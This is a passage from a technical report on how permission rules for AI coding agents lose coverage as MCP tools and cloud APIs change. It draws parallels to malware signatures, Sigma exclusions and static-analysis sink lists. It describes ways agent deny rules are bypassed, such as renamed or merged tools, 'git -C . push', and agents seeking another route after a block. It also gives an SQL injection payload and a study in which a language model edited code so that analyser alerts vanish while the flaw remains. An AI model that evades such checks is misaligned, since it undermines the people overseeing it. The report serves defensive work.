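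In all four cases the newer release is safer. A team that updates gains protection without editing any rule, as Railway's customers did when volume deletion became reversible. The danger comes when a model reads the new definition but an old copy of the server carries out the call. Kim and Kang created this situation by running two old and two new copies of the GitHub server behind one address. Whenever a call written for version 1.4.0 reached an old copy, the server requested a public project. They also showed that calls stating `private: true` had the same effect in both versions.

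A tool can also change while a call is waiting for a person's approval. Using an artificial tool, the same authors changed a default during that wait. In all 12 trials, the call ran with the new default after approval, so its effect differed from the one the person had approved.

Kim and Kang chose releases around known changes, so their results can't show how common such changes are. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring a rate in *ProbeID*. They sent fixed test inputs to 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks, removed details such as timestamps from the replies, and compared each reply with the first. Seven tools (12%) gave different replies although their version numbers had not changed. Three of the seven changed after the same versions were reinstalled.

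A tool's replies can change while its actions stay the same, since it may return newer data from outside. This method also can't detect a tool that starts copying data elsewhere but gives the same replies. With only 16 servers, the 12% mainly shows that a tool's behaviour can change even when its version number is pinned.

### Growth of a cloud provider's API

Cloud services continually add operations, and outsiders have counted those of AWS several times. AWS access policies are made up of named actions, such as `s3:ListBucket`, which lets a caller list stored files. Security Boulevard's *amazon web services identity and access management by the numbers* (2020) gives an early total. *AWS IAM definitions in Datasette* (Willison, 2021) uses a list extracted from AWS's documentation. The latest count comes from trackiam, a project listed on Ecosyste.ms and last updated in May 2025.

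| Date | Actions | Services | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 7,959 | 248 | Security Boulevard |
| November 2021 | 10,441 | 280 | Willison |
| May 2025 | 18,883 | 424 | Ecosyste.ms |

That is growth of about 21% a year, or roughly 200 new actions a month. The three counts used different methods, so the total growth is more reliable than the growth from one row to the next. In 2020, about half of the actions could write or change something. If that proportion has held, AWS adds around a hundred such actions each month. Most are harmless in ordinary use, and many belong to services that a given team will never use.

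How this growth reaches an agent depends on how the provider packages it. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Alibaba Cloud, which has between 10,000 and 100,000 API operations. The system turns each operation into one MCP tool, so a new operation appears as a new tool name. The company's Security Center service alone accounts for more than 900 tools.

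AWS chose the opposite design. AWS (2025) previewed an MCP server covering more than 15,000 API operations, including those of newly released services. The finished version lets agents call any AWS API through a single tool, `call_aws`, and AWS promises to support new operations within days of their launch (AWS, 2026). Because new actions become available under the same tool name, a rule for `call_aws` has the same drawback as a wildcard rule for a whole server. Finer limits have to come from the AWS account's permissions, which still apply to each request.

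### From MCP servers to command-line programs

Many agents do most of their work in a shell, and the figures for MCP servers probably overstate how fast old shell programs change. Many scripts depend on the options of `git` and `rm` and would break if those options changed. MCP developers have more freedom, because a model reads the current tool descriptions before it makes a call and can often adjust to a new name. MCP is also only two years old, and its tools may change less often as it matures.

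A command-line program installed on a laptop stays the same until somebody upgrades it, whereas the operator of a remote MCP server can change its tools for every user at once. But command-line programs have no standard input schema, so a check like SchemaCaps has nothing to compare when a program changes.

Cloud command-line programs are the important exception. According to AWS, coding agents asked to build infrastructure tend to use its command-line program, `aws`. AWS's *Welcome to botocore* explains that this program is built on a code library called botocore, and new API operations reach users through updates to the library. SUSE's change log, *python botocore.changes*, shows that these additions are routine. One update adds `SendFeedback` and `ListInvestigations` to a security service, along with changes to several other services. The growth of roughly a fifth per year in AWS actions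 is therefore a better guide to how quickly `aws` gains commands than any of the MCP figures.

A well-chosen pattern can cover part of that growth. A deny rule for `aws * delete-*` would match many future deletion commands, provided AWS keeps its usual naming. But the rule misses `aws s3 rm`, which deletes stored files, and `aws ec2 terminate-instances`, which permanently shuts down rented computers.

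It is harder to establish how many of the changing tools agents use. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) found 78,302 candidate MCP servers in June 2026. They also searched public code repositories for configuration files that name the servers a project uses, and matched 5,138 project-server pairs, so at most 7% of the candidates appear in a matched configuration. The true share is higher because the search missed private projects. Even so, much of the change researchers have measured probably happens in tools that hardly any agent calls, and a team would learn more about its own coverage from a log of the tools its agents used last month than from these measurements.

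## What malware signatures and intrusion rules show about ageing

No one has yet measured what an unchanged set of agent rules still catches after several years. Rules against malware and network attacks have a much longer history, and researchers can study millions that are public. They work much like Claude Code or Codex rules. Someone describes something harmful as a pattern, and software checks each new file, message or command against it.

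### How a signature is made and matched

A signature is a pattern that identifies known malware or a known attack. YARA is the usual language for signatures that match files. Suppose an analyst has collected several copies of a password-stealing program and noticed that they share an upload path, an odd label and a short run of machine code. A YARA rule for this invented program might be:

```yara
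rule Example_Password_Stealer
{
    strings:
        $path  = "/upload/passwords.zip"
        $label = "qx7_lock"
        $code  = { 55 8B EC 6A 01 E8 ?? ?? ?? ?? 83 C4 04 }
    condition:
        2 of them
}
```

`$path` and `$label` are ordinary text. `$code` is machine code written as hexadecimal bytes. Each `??` accepts any byte, because that part of the code is an address that differs between builds. YARA reports a match when a file contains any two of the three strings, so the rule still matches if the program's author changes only the upload path, but not if the author also changes the label.

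Software can also extract such patterns. *AutoPYara* (2026) includes a rule generated from a group of 613 related malware files. The rule consists of five byte sequences, and a file must contain all five to match.

Sigma is a format for rules that search logs, the records computers keep of events such as logins and program starts. Each organization converts the rules into the query language of its own log system. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, explain one rule from the public Sigma repository part by part. It looks for misuse of `certutil`, a Windows program for managing certificates that can also disguise a file by encoding it as text. Shortened, and with simpler labels, the rule is:

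```yaml
logsource:
    category: process_creation
    product: windows
detection:
    program:
        - Image|endswith: '\certutil.exe'
        - OriginalFileName: 'CertUtil.exe'
    option:
        CommandLine|contains: '-encode'
    condition: program and option
```

The two lines under `program` are alternatives, so a renamed copy of `certutil` still matches if its embedded details include the original name. The rule is similar to an agent rule on a shell command, but it raises an alert after the program has started, whereas an agent rule is applied before the command runs.

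Snort and Suricata are programs that similarly compare network traffic with rules. *RuleAutoPilot* (Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reproduces a Suricata rule that raises an alert when a computer looks up `antivirus-update.top`, an address that one family of malware used to contact its operators. The rule comes from Emerging Threats Open, a free, frequently updated collection.

Engineers usually write network rules from a few samples of malicious and harmless traffic. Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026), in *How It's Made*, studied the process in workshops where 60 people wrote 3,146 valid Suricata rules. Participants could test their rules on older traffic or traffic from common systems, while hidden tests used newer traffic or rarer systems. Participants had trouble writing rules that also worked on the hidden tests, and experience made little difference. So a new rule may already miss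 variants of the attack it describes.

### Three separate effects

A threat can get past a set of rules because nobody has written a rule for it yet, because it has changed since the rule was written, or because a maintainer has added an exclusion, which stops a rule from triggering in a given case. The victim may not be able to tell which of these happened. Frequent updates shorten the wait for a first rule and repair rules that no longer catch a changed threat, but maintenance also causes exclusions to accumulate.

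When nobody edits an agent's rule file, missing rules for new tools and rules that no longer match altered tools both count as coverage decay. Exclusions do not, because somebody has to edit the file to add them. A team that keeps its rules up to date could still lose coverage by adding exclusions.

### Waiting for the first rule

Rehman and colleagues cite a count by the testing institute AV-TEST of more than 450,000 new samples of malware and unwanted software every day. One rule can cover thousands of samples, so analysts need far fewer rules than samples, but they still can't examine every sample by hand.

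Publicity greatly affects how soon malware gets its first rule. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) draws on 8.4 million YARA rules from 1,853 GitHub repositories and measures the time from public disclosure to the first rule for 14 malware families. WannaCry, ransomware that made headlines around the world, had a rule the same day, and Sunburst, a backdoor hidden in a software update, had one within two days. The first rule took 79 days for BlackCat, another kind of ransomware, 1,236 days for Emotet, and 4,589 days (over twelve years) for QakBot, which criminals use to install other malware.

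The longest delays are probably overstated. The study dated the first rule for each malware family by searching for commit messages and file names that mention the family, so it would miss a rule added to a large general file under a vague message, or one in a commercial product. The contrast between famous and obscure malware is more believable than the twelve-year figure, because the collection as a whole also has many rules for ransomware and few for the programs that deliver it.

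The timing of network intrusion rules varies similarly. Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, followed 40,884 Emerging Threats signatures for Snort from December 2007 to September 2016 and matched them to 176 publicly catalogued software flaws. Many signatures appeared on the day the flaw was disclosed, and some more than a month earlier because their writers had other sources. A significant share appeared two weeks or more after disclosure.

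Even a few days can be too long to wait for a new signature. On 3 December 2025, researchers disclosed React2Shell, a flaw with the highest severity rating in software that runs many websites. Nobody had reported attacks at the time, but within five days defenders saw intruders active on vulnerable machines. According to Rehman and colleagues, Suricata and Snort signatures were already circulating in those five days, along with the recorded attack traffic they were derived from.

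### What neglected repositories can and cannot show

Public YARA rules look badly neglected. Half of the repositories that Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues examined had gone at least 782 days without an update, and only 30.7% had been updated in the past year. The 8.4 million rules reduced to about 94,400 distinct patterns, because people share rules by copying them. When the original author corrects a rule, the copies do not change.

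The study also reports a median "technical lag" of 1,525 days, or 4.2 years. This sounds like the age at which rules stop working, but it measures how slowly copies spread. For a pattern *c* and a repository *r* that mostly copies rules from others,

lag(*c*, *r*) = *t*(*c*, *r*) − *t*ₛ(*c*),

where *t*ₛ(*c*) is the time the pattern first appeared in its source repository and *t*(*c*, *r*) is the earliest time *r* committed a file containing it. If somebody starts a collection in 2024 and copies in a rule from 2014, the lag is ten years, even if the rule still catches everything it was meant to catch. One huge collection of more than 2.4 million rules had an average lag of 3,021 days, while some rule sets curated by security companies had none.

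Testing the old rules on real files could show whether they still work. The same team took rules that appeared in at least three repositories and ran them on 4,026 malware samples and 2,000 harmless files. Some rules raised many false alarms. One that looks for a common Windows function raised 372, and one that looks for text in a common encoding raised 1,337. Yet the shared rules averaged 99.45 out of 100 in an automated check of how well they were written. That check examines a rule's text, so it can't show whether harmless files contain the same pattern.

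The paper also describes the rules' recall as low but gives no overall figure. Most YARA rules target one malware family, so a good rule would match only a small part of a mixed collection. The team scored only rules that matched at least one file. This was reasonable, since a rule with no match might target malware that wasn't in the collection, but a rule whose target had changed beyond recognition would also match nothing and be excluded. The paper doesn't break down the results by age, so they can't show whether older rules detect less.

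### Old rules on newer threats

A signature may match less often over time because criminals have abandoned the attack or because they have changed it so that the rule misses it. Only the second reduces the defender's coverage. Katz and Livshits modelled abandonment. Their simulation assumed that matches for each signature decline along a fixed curve, an assumption they took from earlier research on 75 million recorded attacks. The decline is therefore an input to the simulation and does not measure how many changed attacks the signatures missed.

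They worried that rule sets only grow. Additions to the Snort collection far outnumbered removals, and in their tests scanning time rose roughly in proportion to the number of signatures. They proposed applying old signatures to only a sample of traffic, which in simulation removed about 20% of false positives but also missed some attacks.

Attackers' changes most clearly affect rules that name one address. Rehman and colleagues note that such rules lose coverage when malware operators move to new servers. Once the operators abandon `antivirus-update.top`, its rule can catch only computers that still carry the older malware. Machine-learned malware detectors also lose accuracy as malware changes, but a rule for a single address can suddenly become useless.

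Direct measurements of this loss are hard to find. Asad, Adhikari and Gashi (2023), in *A Perspective-Retrospective Analysis of Diversity...*, came close by running labelled traffic from 2017 and 2018 through Snort and Suricata rule sets from 2017 to 2020, which kept the attacks fixed while the rules changed. But no rule set was more than two years older than the traffic, so the study can't show how well rules work when left unchanged for longer.

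Newer rules can also miss old threats. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes a test of 50,010 current Emerging Threats Open rules on traffic recorded in 2011 from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. None of the rules detected the threat, although 475 of them were for botnets and their control servers. The test used one recording of one botnet, and nobody has shown that the rules of 2011 would have caught it. The result may also depend on settings, because many Suricata rules apply only to traffic leaving addresses that the user has listed as their own network.

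### Ten incidents that only old rules caught

The best evidence that old rules can keep their value comes from *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 390 days of records from a security operations centre, a team that watches customers' networks for attacks. The records covered two customers, a large educational institution and an IT company. The centre used about 290,000 rules and updated them daily. The rules produced about 30 million alerts, and the centre confirmed 42 incidents in which at least one step of an attack had succeeded.

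Ten of the 42 incidents triggered only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, so a centre that deleted such rules would have missed about a quarter of the incidents. The oldest of these rules had gone more than nine years without an update. Rules between one and seven days old helped catch seven incidents. Four of these triggered no other rule, so a centre that ran a week behind on its updates would have missed about a tenth of the incidents.

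These counts give rough limits on how fast the rule set would have decayed without upkeep. Had the centre stopped updating two years before each incident, it would still have caught at least the ten that only old rules caught, and at most 38, since the four that only week-old rules caught would have been missed. Coverage of the 42 incidents after two years would thus lie between 24% and 90%. At a constant monthly loss *d*,

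(1 − *d*)²⁴ = 0.24 gives *d* ≈ 5.8%, and (1 − *d*)²⁴ = 0.90 gives *d* ≈ 0.4%.

The range is wide, but it comes from real incidents, unlike the 1%, 3% and 10% used earlier to illustrate the formula for agents. The true value is probably some way below 5.8%, for two reasons. Other incidents must have triggered both an old rule and a newer one. Most rule updates also change only descriptive details, so some rules that looked recent had old detection logic.

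The 42 incidents, however, are only those the centre detected. The centre believes it missed none, based on its contact with customers, but everyone could easily have missed an attack that no rule matched. If there were such attacks, both the old rules and the full set had lower coverage than these figures suggest. The sample is also small, and one customer's sensors mostly monitored the servers that look up internet addresses, which favours rules about addresses.

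### Which rules last

One of the old rules, last updated in 2014, targets a botnet called Zeus. Malware of this kind generates a new list of domain names to try, so blocking one name does little harm to its operators. Most of the names don't exist, so the rule looks for repeated failed lookups of names with the structure Zeus produces, rather than for any particular name. Years later, it detected an infection by different malware that generated names in a similar way.

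Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues recommend matching the parts of an attack that stay the same across cases. When the remote-control program DarkVNC contacts its operators, for example, the victim's computer name and a random identifier vary, but the message format and the word "DarkVNC" do not. A rule can also miss an attack when extra text appears in the middle of the pattern it looks for. A rule that looks for `/login.cgi?cli=` misses `/login.cgi?foo=bar&cli=`, while matching `/login.cgi?` and `cli=` separately catches both. The Codex rule that misses `git -C . push` has the same weakness.

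More general patterns can produce more false alarms. The study compared 182 rules in six groups, with the rules in each group targeting similar attacks. In three groups, rules with more general patterns produced significantly more unnecessary alerts, about 0.8 to 1.9 more a day per rule. Allowing the pattern to appear in more positions had no significant effect, but some groups were very small (one had nine rules), so the study could have missed a real increase in unnecessary alerts. Still, a rule author who wants a pattern to last might sensibly start by allowing it to appear in more positions.

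The centre still relied mostly on short-lived rules. Rules that look for suspicious domain names contributed to 32 of the 42 incidents, and most of those rules name a specific domain. The centre could rely on them because it received new ones every day. Without that supply, it would have depended on the few general rules that happened to keep working. Only 791 of its rules triggered during the study, not counting some 9,000 that the centre treats as background information.

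### How maintainers revise rules

Rules in active public collections change often after publication. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, traced 6,859 rules through the Sigma repository and a similar one from Splunk, a company that sells log-search software. About 56% of the rules had their matching logic revised at least once, not counting edits to a rule's description or format. For those rules, the median time to the first revision was 60 days in Sigma and 148 days in Splunk's repository.

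Much of this is early correction, but among rules with at least three years of history, about 30% in Sigma and 32% in Splunk's repository were revised more than two years after they were written. One Splunk rule, which looks for signs of an intruder moving between computers, stayed the same for ten quarters. Its maintainers then excluded a folder used by Microsoft's software-deployment tool, because ordinary deployments were setting off the alert.

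Maintainers fix false alarms in quicker succession than they extend coverage. In Sigma, the median interval between successive revisions was 32 days for those meant to reduce false positives and 125 days for those meant to catch more. In Splunk's repository, the intervals were 110 and 187 days. Long and Evans used a language model to infer each revision's purpose from the rule's text, and its labels mostly agreed with a separate structural comparison. The likely reason for the difference is that false alarms bring complaints and gaps in coverage rarely do, as is also the case with agent rules.

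Network rules get less of this attention. Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi cite earlier research in which most network rules never had their detection logic updated and operations centres commonly disabled noisy rules instead of rewriting them. Disabling a rule removes all of its coverage, so it is often better to add an exclusion for the harmless activity that triggers it.

### Why exclusions pile up

Suppose the company's backup program legitimately uses `certutil -encode` every night, and the Sigma rule raises an alert each time. The maintainer can add an exclusion in a few lines:

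```yaml
    backup:
        ParentImage|endswith: '\backup-agent.exe'
    condition: program and option and not backup
```

The rule now ignores any use of `certutil` started by a program called `backup-agent.exe`. This stops the nightly alerts, but it also lets an intruder evade the rule by giving malware the same file name.

Real exclusions follow the same logic. In December 2022 a Sigma maintainer changed a rule that watches for the deletion of important scheduled tasks, because each upgrade of Microsoft's antivirus program deleted and recreated its own tasks. The rule now ignores deletions by any account whose name ends in `$`, which marks a computer's account rather than a person's. Katz and Livshits describe an earlier case involving a network rule for suspicious file-transfer servers. In April 2016 a user complained that the rule was reacting to ordinary email traffic on port 110,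 one of the numbered channels that network programs use. Within two days the maintainers had excluded that port, bringing the number of ports the rule ignored to twelve.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted changes to exclusions in nine years of Sigma's history. In 8,234 revisions to matching logic, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended with more than they started with and 37 with fewer. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after maintainers added them. About half of the removals happened within six months of the exclusion's addition.

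The analyst who receives the false alarm has an immediate reason to add an exclusion. They know which program caused the alarm and can silence it with a small edit. The alternatives are worse because the analyst usually has no authority to remove the backup program, a more precise rule takes time to write and test, and deleting the rule gives up its coverage.

Removing an exclusion later is harder, because a maintainer would have to find out why it is there, whether the company still uses the backup program, and whether anything else now depends on the alerts being suppressed. No alert prompts this work, since the exclusion has stopped the alerts, and Sigma rules don't carry an expiry date for exclusions. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also found that exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the only ones in the collection for a given attack technique. If maintainers prioritised reviews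 by risk, they would presumably have reached those exclusions sooner.

An extreme example is a rule that raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component for managing backup copies of files, which ransomware often does before encrypting a disk. The study lists 27 exclusions in the rule's history, and 24 are still in force. Maintainers replaced the other three with rewritten versions. In October 2022 they added an exclusion for everything under `C:\Program Files` and asked users, in a comment, to replace it with the particular programs they run. The broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later, and it stays in effect for anyone who downloads the rule without reading the comment.

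How much coverage these exclusions remove depends on whether an attacker's program can match them. A program with no special privileges could match about 64% of the file paths and names in exclusions by choosing its file name or location. Another 33% are in protected system folders, where an intruder would first need higher privileges. The study observed no attacks, so it doesn't show how often attackers have used these exclusions.

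Sigma rules also gain coverage, so the count of exclusions doesn't show that they catch less overall than they used to. Long and Evans classed more Sigma revisions as expanding coverage (41%) than as reducing false positives (30%). The detection of exclusions was imperfect. One author checked a sample by hand, confirmed 48 of the 58 cases that could be decided, and left more than a fifth of the whole sample undecided. But errors on that scale would not bring a ratio of 5.4 to 1 down to even.

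### How far the comparison with agents holds

Narrow exclusions are harder to add to agent rules than to Sigma rules. Claude Code and Codex both apply the strictest matching rule, so a user who is tired of seeing `rm -rf build` blocked can't exempt that folder from a general rule against `rm -rf` and has to rewrite or delete the rule. A false block may therefore lead to a greater loss of coverage than a false alarm from a Sigma rule does. Users also have more reason to act on a false block, because it interrupts their work, while an alert only adds to an analyst's queue. Users' own allow rules are more like Sigma exclusions, because they stop prompts as exclusions stop alerts, and both tend to stay in place.

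The largest difference between malware signatures and agent rules is who causes the change. Malware authors alter their programs to escape detection, so the attacks that change are often the ones the rules were catching. Most tool makers aren't trying to evade rules. When GitHub merged its tools, for example, the effect on deny rules was accidental. For the same amount of change, coverage should therefore fall more slowly for agent rules than for malware signatures. This advantage shrinks if agents look for another route after a rule blocks them.

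Tool makers also describe their tools in advance, so a team could in principle read an MCP server's tool list and write a rule before an agent makes its first call, whereas a malware analyst has to wait for a sample or a report. The long delays for obscure malware therefore don't show how long a first agent rule must take, but they do show how long people may leave a risk unaddressed when it gets no publicity.

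Malware has to get onto a computer, and defenders have many chances to stop it on the way. An agent, by contrast, may start using an unlisted tool during ordinary work, because a colleague connected a server or because the task required the tool. Malware defenders can also share the work, since a good WannaCry rule is useful everywhere. In the YARA repositories, ten authors accounted for 80% of all rule adoption. But a company's rule for its own `deploy` tool is of little use to anyone else, so much of the upkeep falls on the team that runs the agent.

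Harmful tool calls are also harder to collect and label than malware. A password stealer is malicious on every computer, and a rule author can test a signature on thousands of known samples. The effect of `make clean` depends on the project, so identifying which calls in a log did damage also requires the surrounding files and the user's request.

The rarity of real attacks adds to the difficulty. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements from one operations centre where only 0.01% of alerts came from true attacks, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. As an invented example, if one agent call in 10,000 were harmful and the rules blocked 1% of harmless calls, a user would see about a hundred false blocks for every harmful call the agent attempted. The maintainer would have plenty of false blocks for testing whether an edit makes the rules less disruptive,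 but could not tell from a single harmful call whether the edited rules still stop other harmful calls.

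## What static analysis shows about lists of dangerous functions

A static analyser looks for flaws in a program by examining its code without running it. Many analysers depend on hand-written lists of library functions that can do harm, and these lists become incomplete when programmers start using other libraries. A switch to a new database library isn't an attempt to evade the analyser, and most changes to agents' tools aren't attempts at evasion either. Static analysis is therefore a closer parallel to agent rules than malware signatures are, because malware writers do try to evade detection.

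### A ten-line program with one flaw

Taint analysis is a form of static analysis that traces untrusted data through a program. The data enters at a source, a function that returns data an outsider controls. It does damage if it arrives at a sink, a function that such data must not reach. This small web program in Python looks up a customer's orders:

```python
 1  import sqlite3
 2  from flask import Flask, request
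 3  app = Flask(__name__)
 4  @app.route("/orders")
 5  def orders():
 6      name = request.args["name"]
 7      query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
 8      db = sqlite3.connect("shop.db")
 9      rows = db.execute(query)
10      return str(rows.fetchall())
```

A visitor who gives the name `Ada` sees Ada's orders. A visitor who gives the name `' OR '1'='1` changes the meaning of the query, because the quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes a condition that is always true. The program then returns everybody's orders. This flaw is an SQL injection, and a taint analyser finds it as follows:

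1. On line 6, `request.args` is on the list of sources, so the analyser marks `name` as tainted.
2. Line 7 joins `name` to other text. Joining passes taint on, so `query` is tainted too.
3. On line 9, `query` becomes the first argument of `execute`, which is on the list of sinks for SQL injection. The analyser raises an alert and shows the path from line 6 to line 9.

The usual fix is `db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))`, which makes the database treat the name as a plain value. The tainted data is now in the second argument, which isn't a sink, so the alert rightly disappears. A good list entry therefore names the argument as well as the function. Other fixes pass the data through a sanitizer, a function that makes it safe, and the analyser stops tracing there.

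In general, let *S*, *T* and *Z* be the places in a program that match the lists of sources, sinks and sanitizers. The analyser raises an alert when data can flow along a path

*v₁* → *v₂* → … → *vₙ*, with *v₁* ∈ *S*, *vₙ* ∈ *T* and no *vᵢ* ∈ *Z*.

The engine works out the paths from the code, but *S*, *T* and *Z* depend on what people have written in the lists.

Suppose the team now replaces `sqlite3` with `quickdb`, an invented library that is new enough to have no entries. Three lines change:

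```python
 1  import quickdb
 8      db = quickdb.open("shop.db")
 9      rows = db.run(query)
```

The same visitor can still read every order. The analyser still marks `query` as tainted, but `run` isn't on the list of sinks, so *T* is empty and the alert disappears. The team gets the same clean report it would have got if it had fixed the flaw.

A missing entry midway along a path has the same result. Analysers usually don't trace data inside libraries, so they also need entries describing how each library function passes data on. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, explain that an analyser treats a call without such an entry as passing on no taint. If line 7 built the query with a function from an unlisted text library, the trace would end there, even with the `sqlite3` entry still in place.

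Cao and his co-authors also measured how easily rewriting code can make an alert disappear. They took 172 real flaws that CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, detects in JavaScript packages. For each flaw, they had a language model rewrite one function so that the change looked like plausible maintenance but kept the flaw. Within three attempts, 26.2% of the alerts disappeared. The model had seen the alerts, and when it refactored the same functions without seeing them, none disappeared, so 26.2% is not the rate at which everyday edits lose alerts.

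### Entries that must follow the library

Bastani, Aiken and colleagues noted in *Active Learning of Points-To Specifications* (2017) that people must update hand-written entries for a library whenever it changes. They had spent two years writing entries for Java's standard library to use in checking Android apps, and the set was still incomplete.

Their program ATLAS writes entries by guessing how data moves through a library, then writing and running a short test. For example, a test of a container stores an object with `set`, calls `get` and checks whether the same object returns. ATLAS produced more than five times as many entries as the team had written by hand, and using them in place of the hand-written ones raised the recall of an analysis of 46 apps by 52%. But tests like these show only how data moves, not which functions are dangerous.

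Dutta, Lahiri and colleagues (2021), in *InspectJS*, looked for missing sinks in the way programs use a library. If data from a known source goes through a known sanitizer and then into an unlisted function, the programmer probably had a reason to clean it, and the function may be a sink. InspectJS gives each candidate a score *p* between 0 and 1, then adjusts it by comparing the surrounding code with the code around known sinks:

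new score = ½[*p* + ½(*z*₁ + *z*₂)].

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the highest similarities found for the surrounding statement and the surrounding function. An engineer reviews the ranked candidates and can dismiss a wrong one along with all those that resemble it.

One gap it helped find was in CodeQL's entries for Mongoose, a popular database library. CodeQL listed the function `findByIdAndUpdate` as a sink but not `findOneAndUpdate`, which also takes a database query. The maintainers have since added the missing function.

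An experienced CodeQL engineer checked 16,588 of the candidates and confirmed only 679 (4.1%) as real sinks. Dismissing similar candidates together would have reduced the work to about 3,600 decisions, but it would also have dismissed ten real sinks, and Dutta and colleagues chose the settings for this grouping after seeing which candidates were real.

A second experiment comes close to testing the repair of an old list. The team took older versions of CodeQL's queries, added the sinks that InspectJS predicted, and counted how many of the alerts found only by the newer versions came back. The figures are averages over three runs:

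| Type of flaw | Alerts missing from the old version | Recovered | Other new alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to files outside the intended folder | 58 | 46 | 1,909 |
| Script injected into a web page | 15 | 14 | 406 |
| Injected database query | 303 | 267 | 720 |

InspectJS recovered 87% of the missing alerts, but raised about nine others for each one it recovered. Some of the extra alerts may be real flaws that the newer version also missed. The experiment doesn't show how fast a list loses coverage, because many of the added sinks may have existed all along without anyone listing them. By the time of *Beware of the Unexpected* (2023), CodeQL had an experimental feature that used machine learning to find sources and sinks.

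### Language models that label functions

A language model has usually read documentation and example code for many libraries, so it can often guess what a function does from its name. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, used this to fill in CodeQL's lists for Java programs. IRIS works in four steps:

1. CodeQL collects the library functions that a program calls and the program's own public functions.
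2. A language model labels them as sources or sinks for one type of flaw, using their names, the types of their arguments and some documentation.
3. CodeQL traces the paths between the labelled functions.
4. The language model reads the code along each path and discards paths that look harmless.

CodeQL alone found 27 of 120 known flaws, and IRIS with GPT-4 found 55. The average false discovery rate, the share of alerts that match no known flaw, was 90.0% for CodeQL and 84.8% for IRIS. IRIS's true rate is probably lower, since the team examined 50 of its alerts by hand and judged 27 to be plausible weaknesses.

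GPT-4's labels covered 87% of the sinks on CodeQL's own lists, and more than 70% of the labels in a hand-checked sample were correct. The gain depended on having new labels for both sources and sinks. The analysis found 36 flaws with GPT-4's sources and CodeQL's sinks, but only 24 with CodeQL's sources and GPT-4's sinks, fewer than CodeQL found by itself.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran IRIS again on 105 flaws from the same collection. They also tried a newer model, GPT-5.4, and two coding agents that searched the code directly:

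| Tool | Flaws found, of 105 | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 17 | 211 |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 43 | 801 |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 33 | 443 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 60 | 117 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 275 |

IRIS again found at least about twice as many flaws as CodeQL. With the newer model, it gave fewer warnings and found fewer flaws. The agents did better on both counts, but these flaws were public before their models' training ended, so the models may have memorized some. On current versions of Java projects, the false discovery rate was 77% for CodeQL, 79% for IRIS with GPT-5.4, 82% for Claude Code and 32% for Codex. However, Codex also did most of the judging. People checked a sample of its judgements and agreed with 94% of them.

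The same study has the clearest evidence that missing entries cause missed flaws. It tested CodeQL on 50 memory leaks, in which a program reserves memory and never releases it. CodeQL found three with its standard entries and 28 with an exact list of the functions that reserve and release memory in each project. The engine was the same both times, so the list accounts for the whole difference. CodeQL missed the other 22 because of limits in how its engine traces leaks. Claude Code also improved with the exact list, from 40 leaks to 48.

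*LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (Lin, 2025) describes AdaTaint, a similar system for C and C++. It asks a language model about each function using several prompts and takes the majority answer. It then discards paths that the program could never follow, and a trained classifier filters the remaining alerts. Recall was 75.4%, compared with 71.3% for the same analyser without a language model, and the false-positive rate fell from 38.7% to 17.5%. Most of that fall came from the filtering, since the rate was still 35.7% without it.

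AdaTaint is weaker evidence than IRIS. Its abstract reports an 11.2% gain in recall and 43.7% fewer false positives against baselines that include CodeQL and Joern, another analyser. Neither figure follows from the paper's tables, which contain no results for CodeQL or Joern. The tables do include IRIS, which scored almost the same as AdaTaint.

The language model in IRIS only fills in lists, so IRIS can find only the types of flaw for which it has a query template, as *QLCoder* (2025) points out. QLCoder has the model write whole CodeQL queries. According to *Less Is More* (2026), QLCoder succeeded on 53.4% of a Java benchmark, and did worse when the model could compile and run queries without restriction, because the model did so too often. QLCoder starts from the description of a known flaw and its fix, so its success rate can't be compared with IRIS's.

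### SESAA, which starts with no rules

Melo, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling*, gave the language model still more of the work. In their system, SESAA, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 starts with no queries for Joern, then writes, runs and revises its own. A critic model, Claude Opus 4.8, judges whether each finding is a real flaw and points out code where it suspects the queries missed one. The agent either changes its queries or argues back, and neither model sees the correct answers.

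SESAA keeps the set of queries with the highest score

*F* = min(1, √(*p̂ĉ*) × (1 + *a*)),

where *p̂* is the average share of findings that the critic believes, *ĉ* is the share of its suspected misses that the agent has resolved, and *a* is a bonus of at most 5% for producing findings. An agent that deletes noisy queries raises *p̂* but may lower *ĉ*, which discourages it from buying precision with lost coverage.

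The main test was a set of 1,230 artificial Python cases, 452 of them flawed. Over eight runs, SESAA averaged 73% recall and 78% precision, so about one alert in five was false. Its average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.74. CodeQL scored 0.30 with its ordinary queries and 0.70 after a language model tuned them with access to the correct answers. The gap between 0.74 and 0.70 is within the variation between runs.

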